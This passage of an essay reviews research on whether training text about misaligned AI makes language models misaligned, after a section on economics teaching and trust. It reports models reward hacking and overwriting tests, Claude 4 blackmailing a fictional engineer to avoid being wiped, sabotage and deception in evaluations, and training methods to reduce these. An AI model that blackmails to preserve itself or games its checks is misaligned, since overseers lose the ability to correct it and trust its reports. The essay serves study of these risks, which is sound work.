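In the laboratory game, the principal might not even notice that control had left him worse off. If he requires 10 points and receives 17.5, he has got more than he asked for and may well think the requirement worked. He would recognise the loss only if he knew that the agent would have given 23 without the requirement. The agent's behaviour does not justify his distrust either, because a self-interested agent would have given only 10. In Lowe's terms, control has moved the agent closer to the self-interest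 model without making the model true of her.

Some experimental evidence also supports the other half of the cycle, in which control creates distrust. In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland had people supervise two workers and arranged for them to check on one much more often than on the other. Both workers produced the same amount, so neither had given more reason for distrust, but the supervisors trusted the closely watched worker less and chose to keep checking on him more. They seem to have credited his output to the checks.

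Together, these results could form a vicious circle. Miller and Xu quote the psychologists Enzle and Anderson, who described such a circle in 1993, with surveillance making the watcher suspicious and the watched person unreliable until "Trust and trustworthiness both deteriorate". This account is plausible and probably accurate in some workplaces. But if each step is fairly weak, the effect may fade instead of growing. Suppose every extra hour of supervision a week provokes enough slacking to make the manager add another half an hour. The first extra hour then leads to another half an hour, then a quarter of an hour and so on, but the total increase never exceeds two hours. Supervision spirals only if each extra hour provokes at least another hour. Finding out which happens would require following the same managers and employees for some time, which none of these experiments did.

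### From the classroom to fraud

Ghoshal's charge about Enron depends on a different link, that learning people are opportunistic leads to committing fraud, and none of these studies tests it. The studies of business graduates measure wages, acquisitions and accounting choices, but do not separate the effect of what managers learned about human nature from that of the rest of their degree. The earlier studies tested what students gave, said or valued, but did not follow them into companies. Miller and Xu come closest, but they compare executives who chose to take an MBA with executives who did not, and the practice they measure is mostly legal.

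A direct test would need people assigned more or less at random to learn agency theory, and a record of what they did years later. The judges' course suggests a way to do this. A business school with too few places on a corporate governance course could admit managers by lottery, then compare restated accounts, fines and prosecutions at the companies later run by those who got in and those who did not. Because detected fraud is rare, the comparison would need many managers and many years.

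## Does text about misaligned AI make language models misaligned?

Researchers can control almost all the text a language model learns from, which they cannot do for a manager. They can train several models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems, and compare the results. Because researchers choose the text, there is no selection effect to remove. The few experiments of this kind suggest that text about AI influences how models behave, but adding descriptions of good conduct has had a larger and more consistent effect than adding descriptions of bad conduct.

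### From predicting text to acting as an assistant

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, more carefully selected set of text, which may include longer documents and exam-style questions.

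The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no fixed role. Given the first lines of a recipe, it continues the recipe. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, or let it produce its own answers and reinforce those that score well (reinforcement learning). Most attempts to make models honest and safe take place during post-training.

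The worry about self-fulfilling misalignment arises because a base model instructed that it is an AI assistant will produce whatever its training text makes likely for an AI assistant. Suppose the text includes 100 stories in which an AI learns that its owners plan to switch it off, and in 70 of them it deceives the owners to stay on. A model that had learned only these frequencies would deceive its owners 70 per cent of the time in that position. If the developers added 200 stories in which the AI accepts the decision, the rate would fall to 70 in 300, or 23 per cent.

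Real models also draw on what they have learned about people, animals and much else, so nobody can work out their behaviour by counting stories. But the example shows that a model could misbehave without a motive. A student who expects most people to be selfish can still decide to be generous, whereas when a base model predicts what an AI would write next, that prediction is also how the model behaves.

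Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, an essay he shared on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout (2025). He argued that learning to predict essays that warn AI systems will have bad goals makes a capable model more likely to adopt such goals. He proposed first measuring the effect in existing models, then comparing remedies on a small scale. In Transformer's news article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical".

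One reader, Bronson Schoen, questioned a piece of evidence in the essay. Researchers had used a statistical method to estimate which training passages contributed most to a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Schoen pointed out that the second was a story about a man dying of thirst who is too weak to crawl away from a snake. This suggests that a model can learn about self-preservation without stories about computers.

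Another reader, Raemon, thought that a sufficiently capable AI would rediscover deception by itself, whatever text its developers left out. Turner replied that this missed his point. A model can know what deception is and seldom deceive, and he was asking whether text describing AIs as deceivers makes it deceive more often, not whether developers could hide the idea from it.

### Documents about Claude

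Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment on a similar question in January 2025, a few weeks before Turner's essay. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied whether a model would engage in reward hacking if its training text described it as doing so. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored to get a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, a model that has to write a working program might alter the test so that any program passes.

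Hu and colleagues had a Claude model write two large sets of synthetic documents. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when it can, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking, so a model could not learn the behaviour by copying it. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, and gave them tasks that offered an opportunity to reward hack. One task was to write a persuasive technical review of a phone, and the reward hack was to exaggerate its features or play down its faults.

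In the largest model of the main series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the second. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. Results were less consistent in smaller models. In one of them, the documents describing Claude as a reward hacker caused no increase, and the researchers could not explain why.

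Hu and colleagues also examined the notes that the models wrote before answering. For the largest model, the share of notes in which it reasoned about how to get a high reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on the documents that described Claude as a reward hacker. Training on the documents that described Claude as well behaved made the model hack less, but it also raised this share, to 2.2 per cent. Some of these documents stated that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so they too linked Claude with reward.

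The researchers then tested how later training changed Haiku's behaviour. When they taught it only how to format its answers, the effects of the documents remained. The version trained on the reward-hacking documents tried to overwrite the test in 0.09 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 0.02 per cent for the version trained on neither set. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero and removed nearly all of the increase in deception.

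Milder effects sometimes remained. After every kind of post-training, the model trained on the reward-hacking documents still hacked slightly more than the original, although some of these differences may be due to chance. Reinforcement learning tended to leave more of the effect than supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues thought this was because fine-tuning uses examples from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which the documents have already influenced. They tested the two methods separately and expected that using both in turn, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

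Another experiment suggests that post-training can hide an effect without removing it. After supervised fine-tuning had reduced reasoning about reward to a very low level in all the models, Hu and colleagues gave them tasks that rewarded both honest solutions and hacks. Every model began to hack more, but the one that had trained on the reward-hacking documents returned to reasoning about reward much more often than the others.

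The experiment shows that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour, but under unusual conditions. The reward-hacking set contained about 150 million tokens repeating a few claims about Claude by name, and the models went through it three times at the end of their pretraining. In ordinary web data, such claims are far rarer and mixed with everything else. The measure was also rough. For some tasks, an answer counted as a reward hack if it used pretentious language, which a well-meaning model might also use. Hu and colleagues called the work preliminary and did not think it showed an immediate danger.

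### Four models trained on different text

To find out how ordinary text about AI affects a model, researchers have to control its training from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text in midtraining.

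They compared four base models. The first trained on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out documents that discussed AI and replaced them with others from the same collection. The filter caught any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills". It removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. The third and fourth models trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for the third model and well for the fourth, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

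The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while hiding this from the people who test it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 such questions from books, essays and interviews about AI safety. For 2,671 of them, the researchers generated synthetic documents about similar situations, nearly 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook. This table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

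| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues took these results as evidence that text about AI affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI. The unmatched questions matter most because the model had trained on thousands of pages that prepared it for the matched ones. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points on matched questions and not at all on unmatched ones. Documents about aligned AI lowered it by 36 points on matched questions and by 34 on unmatched ones, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

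The 6-point rise is also less certain than it looks. Training one model cost about $35,000, so Tice and colleagues could not afford to train several on each kind of text. Their margins of error, of 1 or 2 points, come from asking the same questions in eight different ways, so they reflect how much the wording matters but not how much two models trained on the same text would differ by chance. It is a little like comparing one economics student with one history student by questioning each of them eight times. Chance differences in training might explain a gap of 6 points, though they are unlikely to explain one of 36.

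A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The first and third models picked it 45 and 51 per cent of the time on the matched questions, so they showed little overall preference. The added documents had not produced a model that consistently favoured deception or power.

The filtered model provides the most direct evidence about the effect of ordinary training text. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rate by 14 points on matched questions and 18 on unmatched ones. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, including technical articles on machine learning, so the result does not show that negative descriptions caused the higher rate. A model trained on little text about AI may default to acting as a conscientious person would.

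### When the documents come late

The effect of the negative documents depended heavily on when the model trained on them. Tice and colleagues also ran experiments in which they left pretraining unchanged and added the documents only in midtraining, using about a tenth as many. The misaligned-AI documents then raised the rate of misaligned choices to 67 per cent on matched questions and 60 per cent on unmatched ones. When they instead added the same amount in a short extra stage at the end of training, the rates were 74 and 68 per cent. These models did favour the misaligned action, even in situations that the documents had not covered.

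Documents about aligned AI also had more effect when they were added late in training. Adding them at the very end reduced misaligned choices to about 1 per cent on both sets of questions.

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures below come from tests in which the instructions described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

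| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion removed | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned-AI documents in midtraining only | 42% | 38% |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the very end only | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9% | 7% |

The model trained on misaligned-AI documents from the start now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, by 13 points on matched questions and 16 on unmatched ones. This result doesn't fit the idea that descriptions of bad conduct simply make models worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may give a model a clearer representation of bad conduct, and that post-training can then train the model to avoid that conduct. Other researchers have found something similar with toxic language, where leaving some in the pretraining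 text made it easier to train a model not to produce it.

This explanation is incomplete, because the models that trained on the documents late had also learned what misaligned conduct looks like, and they remained worse than the model trained on ordinary text. Perhaps bad examples become useful as a warning only if the model then trains on a lot of other text. The researchers also found a change that post-training cannot explain. Early in midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices fell sharply in the model that had trained on misaligned-AI documents from the start, even though these still made up the same share of its training text. They had no explanation for the drop.

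The web's stories about dangerous AI are mostly spread through pretraining, which is closer to the condition in which the documents did no lasting harm. They are also much less concentrated. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about dangerous AI, describes anything it publishes as "a drop in the ocean". An essay of 5,000 tokens would indeed be one part in 100 million of the web text that Tice and colleagues used, whereas the documents they added in pretraining amounted to about a million such essays. The group's argument is weaker for all writing about AI together, since removing that writing lowered the rate of misaligned choices both before and after post-training.

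### A choice between two written answers

All these percentages measure how often a model selects one of two written answers over the other. The models did not have to deceive anyone or carry out a plan, and they were too limited to do either competently. The questions are therefore more like asking students whether they would return a lost envelope than leaving one in a classroom to see whether they do.

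The better answer to each question is usually obvious. When Tice and colleagues told GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action less than 1 per cent of the time. When they asked it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it did so 99 per cent of the time. The questions therefore distinguish good conduct from bad, but a model can give either kind of answer on request. A small model trained on thousands of documents about well-behaved AIs may have learned to recognise the answer such an AI gives, which often involves reporting a problem or accepting human control. That could produce low misalignment scores on both sets of questions without changing how the model would act in a long and complicated task.

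Several of the researchers' other results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. They tried adding fiction in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a kind and dependable AI companion. These stories did far less to reduce misaligned choices than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The main sets of documents also made little difference to the models' answers on a standard test of personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

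Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about one subject can make it misbehave on many others. The aligned-AI documents did not prevent this either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport, and all of them began to give extreme answers to unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, for instance, the model trained on the aligned-AI documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

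Ordinary methods can also match the best result in the table. OLMo 2, an openly available model of about the same size, was trained without any of the added documents. Under the same instructions, it chose the misaligned action on 8 per cent of matched questions and 4 per cent of unmatched ones. It also scored much higher on tests of general ability, so it may have understood the questions better. Tice and colleagues' post-training was an easy standard to beat, because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests rather than about deception or the pursuit of power.

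Their experiment is therefore good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about its own conduct. It did not show whether the effect extends to the most capable models or to realistic tasks, as OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out when introducing a test on a larger model.

### Training a model to be *homo economicus*

A model that learns to be selfish from economics would be a closer parallel to economics teaching. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 400 solutions to a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. Each solution went through the payoffs step by step and ended with the choice that would earn a self-interested player the most.

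Lu and colleagues then tested the model on this game and two others it had not practised. The table compares it with the original GPT-4o and with 112 people who played the same games in an earlier study.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the first player had cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% |
| Returned money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% |
| Offered an equal split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% |
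| Accepted an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% |

A second player who already knows that her partner has cooperated has nothing to predict, so lower expectations of others cannot explain why the model stopped cooperating in that role. The training had changed how it chose between a larger payoff for itself and a fair result for both players. Some of this change carried over to the trust game, although even after training the model returned money more often than people did.

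In the ultimatum game, the model went on offering equal splits, but this may have been sensible even for a selfish player, because it expected others to reject most unequal offers. When responding to offers itself, in the least generous version, it could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10, and it refused every time. A self-interested player would accept, as 81 per cent of the people did. Training on the self-interest model had moved GPT-4o towards *homo economicus* in one role and away from it in another, which is the difficulty with Lowe's definition of a self-fulfilling theory.

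Like a student's problem set, the worked solutions showed the model how to calculate a selfish choice, but they did not describe people or AI systems as selfish. Lu and colleagues also told the original GPT-4o, which had not had this training, that it was purely self-interested. This had much less effect than the training, and the model still cooperated at a high rate.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a broader set of economics problems, covering topics such as game theory, logic and common biases in decision-making. They reported that the model then played games in a more economically rational way, although it had not practised playing against anyone. But economic rationality does not require selfishness, since a player who works out what her opponent will do and responds well may be pursuing any goal.

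A model may play selfishly even without extra training on economics. Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models designed for mathematics, science and programming, with no extra training. The models hardly ever cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, and they predicted little cooperation from others. This fits Ylikoski's suggestion that better strategic reasoning may be enough to make students defect.

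In at least one setting, the self-interested model was better for other people. Lu and colleagues had models set prices for two competing firms, using instructions that gently encouraged them to keep prices high. The original GPT-4o set prices close to those of a monopolist, while the self-interested version cooperated less and set lower prices, which would have been better for the firms' customers.

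The training did not make the model do worse on standard safety tests either, which covered social bias, factual accuracy, resistance to users trying to get around its safeguards, and unnecessary refusals. None of them tested whether the model would lie or break a promise to increase its own payoff, so the experiment is evidence that a model can learn self-interest from economics exercises, but not that it learns opportunism from them.

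## Does the effect on AI survive later training, and what can developers do?

The models in Tice and colleagues' experiment were small and only had to choose between written answers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic put their models through much more post-training, then let them use tools and work on tasks by themselves. Experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on how much the earlier text still matters by that stage. The most likely reason is that the text matters most in situations post-training has not covered.

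### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested Tice's documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, partly by reinforcement learning. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened the documents' effect or interfered with it.

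On Tice's multiple-choice questions, as expected, the copy trained on good conduct chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on bad conduct chose it least often. However, all three copies did much better than Tice's models, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps shrank further on the questions taken from a textbook, which were less like the documents.

In conversation, the type of document made little consistent difference. Korbak and colleagues ran seven tests, including one that checked whether the model would deceive users in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic. On five of the seven, the copy trained on documents about good conduct scored about the same as the copy trained on documents about bad conduct. The good-conduct copy did better on a test of blackmail, and the bad-conduct copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least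 as well on every test as the copy trained on neither type of document.

The last tests were agentic, meaning the model had to carry out a task instead of just answering. Some gave it a chance to break rules secretly, and others set programming problems that it could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good conduct did best on tests of whether a model would falsify logs or collude with another AI, but worst on one that involved checking a long document.

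Korbak and colleagues had no good explanation for why stories of bad conduct sometimes led to better behaviour. They suggested that both sets of documents made AI misconduct more salient to the model, which then learned good conduct more quickly from reinforcement learning. Tice's team had explained one of its own results similarly. The suggestion is a little surprising here, because the later training did not aim to teach good conduct. But scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail did rise during that training. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise tests, in which case the better scores would not mean better conduct elsewhere.

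The experiment tested only one kind of text, fictional scenarios in which an AI faces a choice. Korbak and colleagues thought that using more documents, different documents, or the same documents earlier in training might have had a more lasting effect.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Two months later, researchers at Anthropic reported much larger and more lasting effects. In 2025 the company had found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads emails showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

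In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for this kind of behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other purposes, such as programming, might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or gaps in safety training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned about AI from text.

They concluded that gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for its behavior in the test. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test Claude was using email by itself. They think that because its training hadn't covered this kind of situation, Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

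Some of the evidence comes from a related test involving the sabotage of cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Safety training seems to have taught the model how Claude behaves more than how an AI should behave. But the model still misbehaved often under its own name, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

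They also tried to change what the model expected of AI by training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After the same conversational training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories. A larger collection of documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AI reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories that helped were about ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI stayed calm or set sensible boundaries.

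The improvement survived reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. However, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make the model harmless, while OpenAI used it to make its model better at solving problems. Geodesic Research, a British AI safety organisation that worked on Tice's experiment, points out that Anthropic did not test its method against later training that pushes a model towards misconduct, or describe the work in enough detail for others to replicate it.

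The choice of reinforcement learning also weakens the argument about causes. Kutasov and colleagues took the models' continued improvement during it as a sign that Claude 4's earlier training had not encouraged blackmail. But training for harmlessness ought to improve a model's conduct. They would have needed to test training on other tasks to find out whether it had made Claude 4 worse.

### Does the cure reveal the cause?

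On the social network X, Anthropic said it believed the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Vermes, *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*). News outlets soon reported the claim, as in Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Vermes complained that Anthropic was blaming the internet for a fault in its own training.

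If adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data makes a model behave better, that does not show that stories about badly behaved AI caused the problem. In the earlier invented example, adding 200 stories of good conduct to 100 about an AI facing shutdown lowered the rate of deception from 70 to 23 per cent. Suppose instead that the original 100 stories were about employees who face dismissal and know their boss's secrets, and that 70 of them resort to blackmail. If the model treated those stories as a guide to its own situation, adding 200 stories about well-behaved AI would lower its rate of blackmail by the same amount, even though it had never read about a badly behaved AI.

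Simon Lermen makes this objection in *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*. (Hyperstition is the idea that writing about something can help bring it into existence.) He offers two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results. The test contains details, such as the affair, whose only purpose in the plot is blackmail, and the model may have continued it like the many human blackmail stories it had read. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak drive for power. In either case, many stories about good AI could have overwhelmed the original cause.

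Changing the AI's name doesn't help choose between these explanations, because all of them are compatible with a model behaving worse when it stops acting as the character that its safety training shaped.

Several readers of Lermen's essay defended Anthropic. One argued that the company's explanation is plausible because the stories at least show that expectations learned from text still influence a model after ordinary post-training. The same reader reasonably added that even if other remedies work better than stories, this doesn't count against the explanation, because the best remedy need not reverse the cause. Lermen accepts that models learn from characters in their training text, and objects only to the claim that evil AI characters in particular were to blame.

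OpenAI's experiment included a more direct test of whether stories about bad AI are the main cause of blackmail, although OpenAI did not present it as one. The copy trained on stories of misaligned AI did better on the blackmail test than the copy trained on no extra documents. If such stories were the main cause, adding 230,000 documents of that kind should have made blackmail more common. The result comes from a different model without safety training, so it does not settle what happened in Claude.

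The best evidence for Anthropic's view is still that Tice's small model improved after the researchers removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion of AI from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues, who did not remove any data, have good evidence that Claude 4's safety training had gaps, and some evidence that the model filled them with what it had learned from text. Their view that this text was mostly science fiction about AI is still a guess.

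### Does post-training matter more?

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that stories about bad AI did not warrant much worry. It was responding to readers who feared that its own scenario of an AI disaster might help cause one. Its main argument was that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, not like the Terminator. Even its unintended faults, such as flattery, tend to come from what post-training rewarded. The group expected the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies spent more on reinforcement learning. It also cited how easily post-training had removed most of the effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

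Several later results support this argument, in addition to OpenAI's experiment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the benefit of training a model on documents about values disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later examples can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules that favours crews with less recent work, and others on documents about dispatchers who always hire the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, and tested them on voyages where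 it was not.

The documents largely determined which crew the largest model, with 110 billion parameters, chose. It picked the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time after training on 190 million tokens about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time after the same amount about profit. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the model trained on the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time.

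This is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples were consistent with both motives, and every example that did distinguish them favored the same one. But real post-training data is also likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong motive. A developer might not notice the damage, because the model that had stopped following the charter still discussed and endorsed it, when asked, about as much as the model that followed it.

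Baines and colleagues ran most versions of their experiment only once, in a much simpler setting than commercial models work in, and they expect AI companies have better methods. Still, the experiment supports the AI Futures Project's view that post-training usually overrides the text a model trained on earlier when the two conflict.

The argument is weaker in situations that post-training does not cover, where there is no conflict. A reader of the group's 2025 article had suggested that in such cases an AI falls back on the characters it learned about in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail in much the same way. OpenAI's results also fit this explanation, since blackmail was the only conversation test on which conduct did not improve during reinforcement learning, and one of only two on which the extra documents made a substantial difference. Developers cannot train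 an AI for every situation, and they might miss one as unusual as the AI discovering that someone is about to shut it down.

Post-training matters more, but that is not reassuring because it can also cause misalignment. The AI Futures Project predicted that training on difficult tasks would teach models to seek success and power. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model on documents could protect it against this kind of harm. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. They then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught the model to cheat nearly every time.

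Earlier research had found that models which learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny hoped this would not happen to a model that regarded cheating as acceptable. After training on the documents, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But in tests for misconduct such as framing a colleague for a crime, once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Telling a model during the reinforcement learning itself that cheating was acceptable worked much better.

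In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents associating reward hackers with a tendency to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents reasoned more in this way after it learned to reward hack. They concluded that documents can create new associations more easily than break old ones, although the experiments used only one model and a fairly small amount of text. This may help explain Anthropic's better results, since documents about Claude largely describe a new character and do not have to correct a model's existing associations with robots.

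The AI Futures Project's other argument, that one more text changes little, has held up well. Even Anthropic's smaller set of stories was as long as 2,800 essays of 5,000 tokens each. An expert the project consulted suggested one possible exception. Text about a particular model, such as Claude, might have more influence than text about AI in general, because later versions could treat it as a description of themselves. Hu and colleagues' documents named Claude, but no single author could write nearly that many.

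### Removing text or adding more

If text about bad AI causes harm, developers can remove it from the pretraining data. This helped in Tice's experiment, but adding text about good AI helped much more. One of the researchers, commenting on Lermen's essay, said that they had therefore not made removal a central recommendation. Removal is also expensive to test, because developers have to repeat pretraining from the beginning.

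It is also hard to know what to remove. Lermen would leave out stories about psychotic machines but keep arguments about why an AI might seek power. Like Turner's reader Raemon, he thinks a very capable AI could work out those arguments by itself, or from history, in which stronger groups have often overpowered weaker ones. It might also find the missing text online and wonder why its developers had hidden it. A reader of Tice and colleagues' own summary similarly worried that removing discussion of AI might make a model better behaved at first but have harmful indirect effects. For example, a model that has never read why people worry about reward hacking may not realise anyone would object to it.

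O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to contain the effect of such text instead of deleting the text. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that can be misaligned in a "quarantine" mode but are otherwise aligned. An invented marker indicates when the model is in that mode. According to Young's summary, this let the researchers control where misalignment spread. Baines and colleagues note that the results were sensitive to how the researchers trained the model and to cues in the prompt, so a developer could not yet rely on the quarantine.

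Adding favourable text is simpler. Tice and colleagues found that adding it in midtraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can start from an existing base model. The added text lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. The main doubt is whether it improves conduct in realistic tasks. OpenAI found no overall improvement in agentic tests, but Anthropic found a large one in its tests of blackmail and sabotage.

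The two companies used different text as well as different post-training. OpenAI's documents were about many fictional AIs making a choice, while Anthropic's described the character and principles of the model it was training. Anthropic also followed its documents with examples of that model behaving well. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in a large model, so it is unclear which mattered.

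### Teaching reasons

Anthropic also compared training that shows a model what to do with training that also explains why. Kutasov and colleagues wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the blackmail test, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI did not take the opportunity. In another version, they first instructed the model that wrote the answers to think carefully about ethics and openness, so that more of its answers explained why the unethical option was wrong. They removed this instruction before training.

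A third set of examples put the user in the difficult position. For instance, someone responsible for the security of a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude gives thoughtful advice, but it has no decision of its own to make.

| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
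| Good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with better reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Training on advice to users worked as well as the largest set of examples with less than 1/28 of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. This matters because a model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models that had not been trained on them.

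Reasons may not be the only cause of the improvement. Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent. The revised answers probably gave better reasons, but they may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded it, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest this caution is wise.

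A model spec, such as Claude's constitution, is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In Model Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, a model trains on documents about its spec before it trains on examples of good conduct. The documents are meant to help it draw the intended lesson from those examples. Jose and Stastny describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which documents linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. When a model later learned one of these traits, it also tended to acquire the other.

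The method could be useful because any set of examples fits more than one motive. A model that politely accepts being switched off in training may have learned to respect human decisions, or only to be polite. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with the trading crews, the documents did determine which motive the model learned from ambiguous examples, which supports the basic idea. The experiment also shows that a small number of contradictory examples can undo the effect.

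They found that documents were less effective at teaching rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment the examples covered only five. The documents raised the largest model's rate of following the other two from 19 to 53 per cent, but a smaller model's only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone apply them. However, some of the charter's rules are rather arbitrary, such as settling ties by a crew's place in a register. A model could not infer that rule from a general principle, whereas it might infer that blackmail is wrong.

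### Writing less about AI risk
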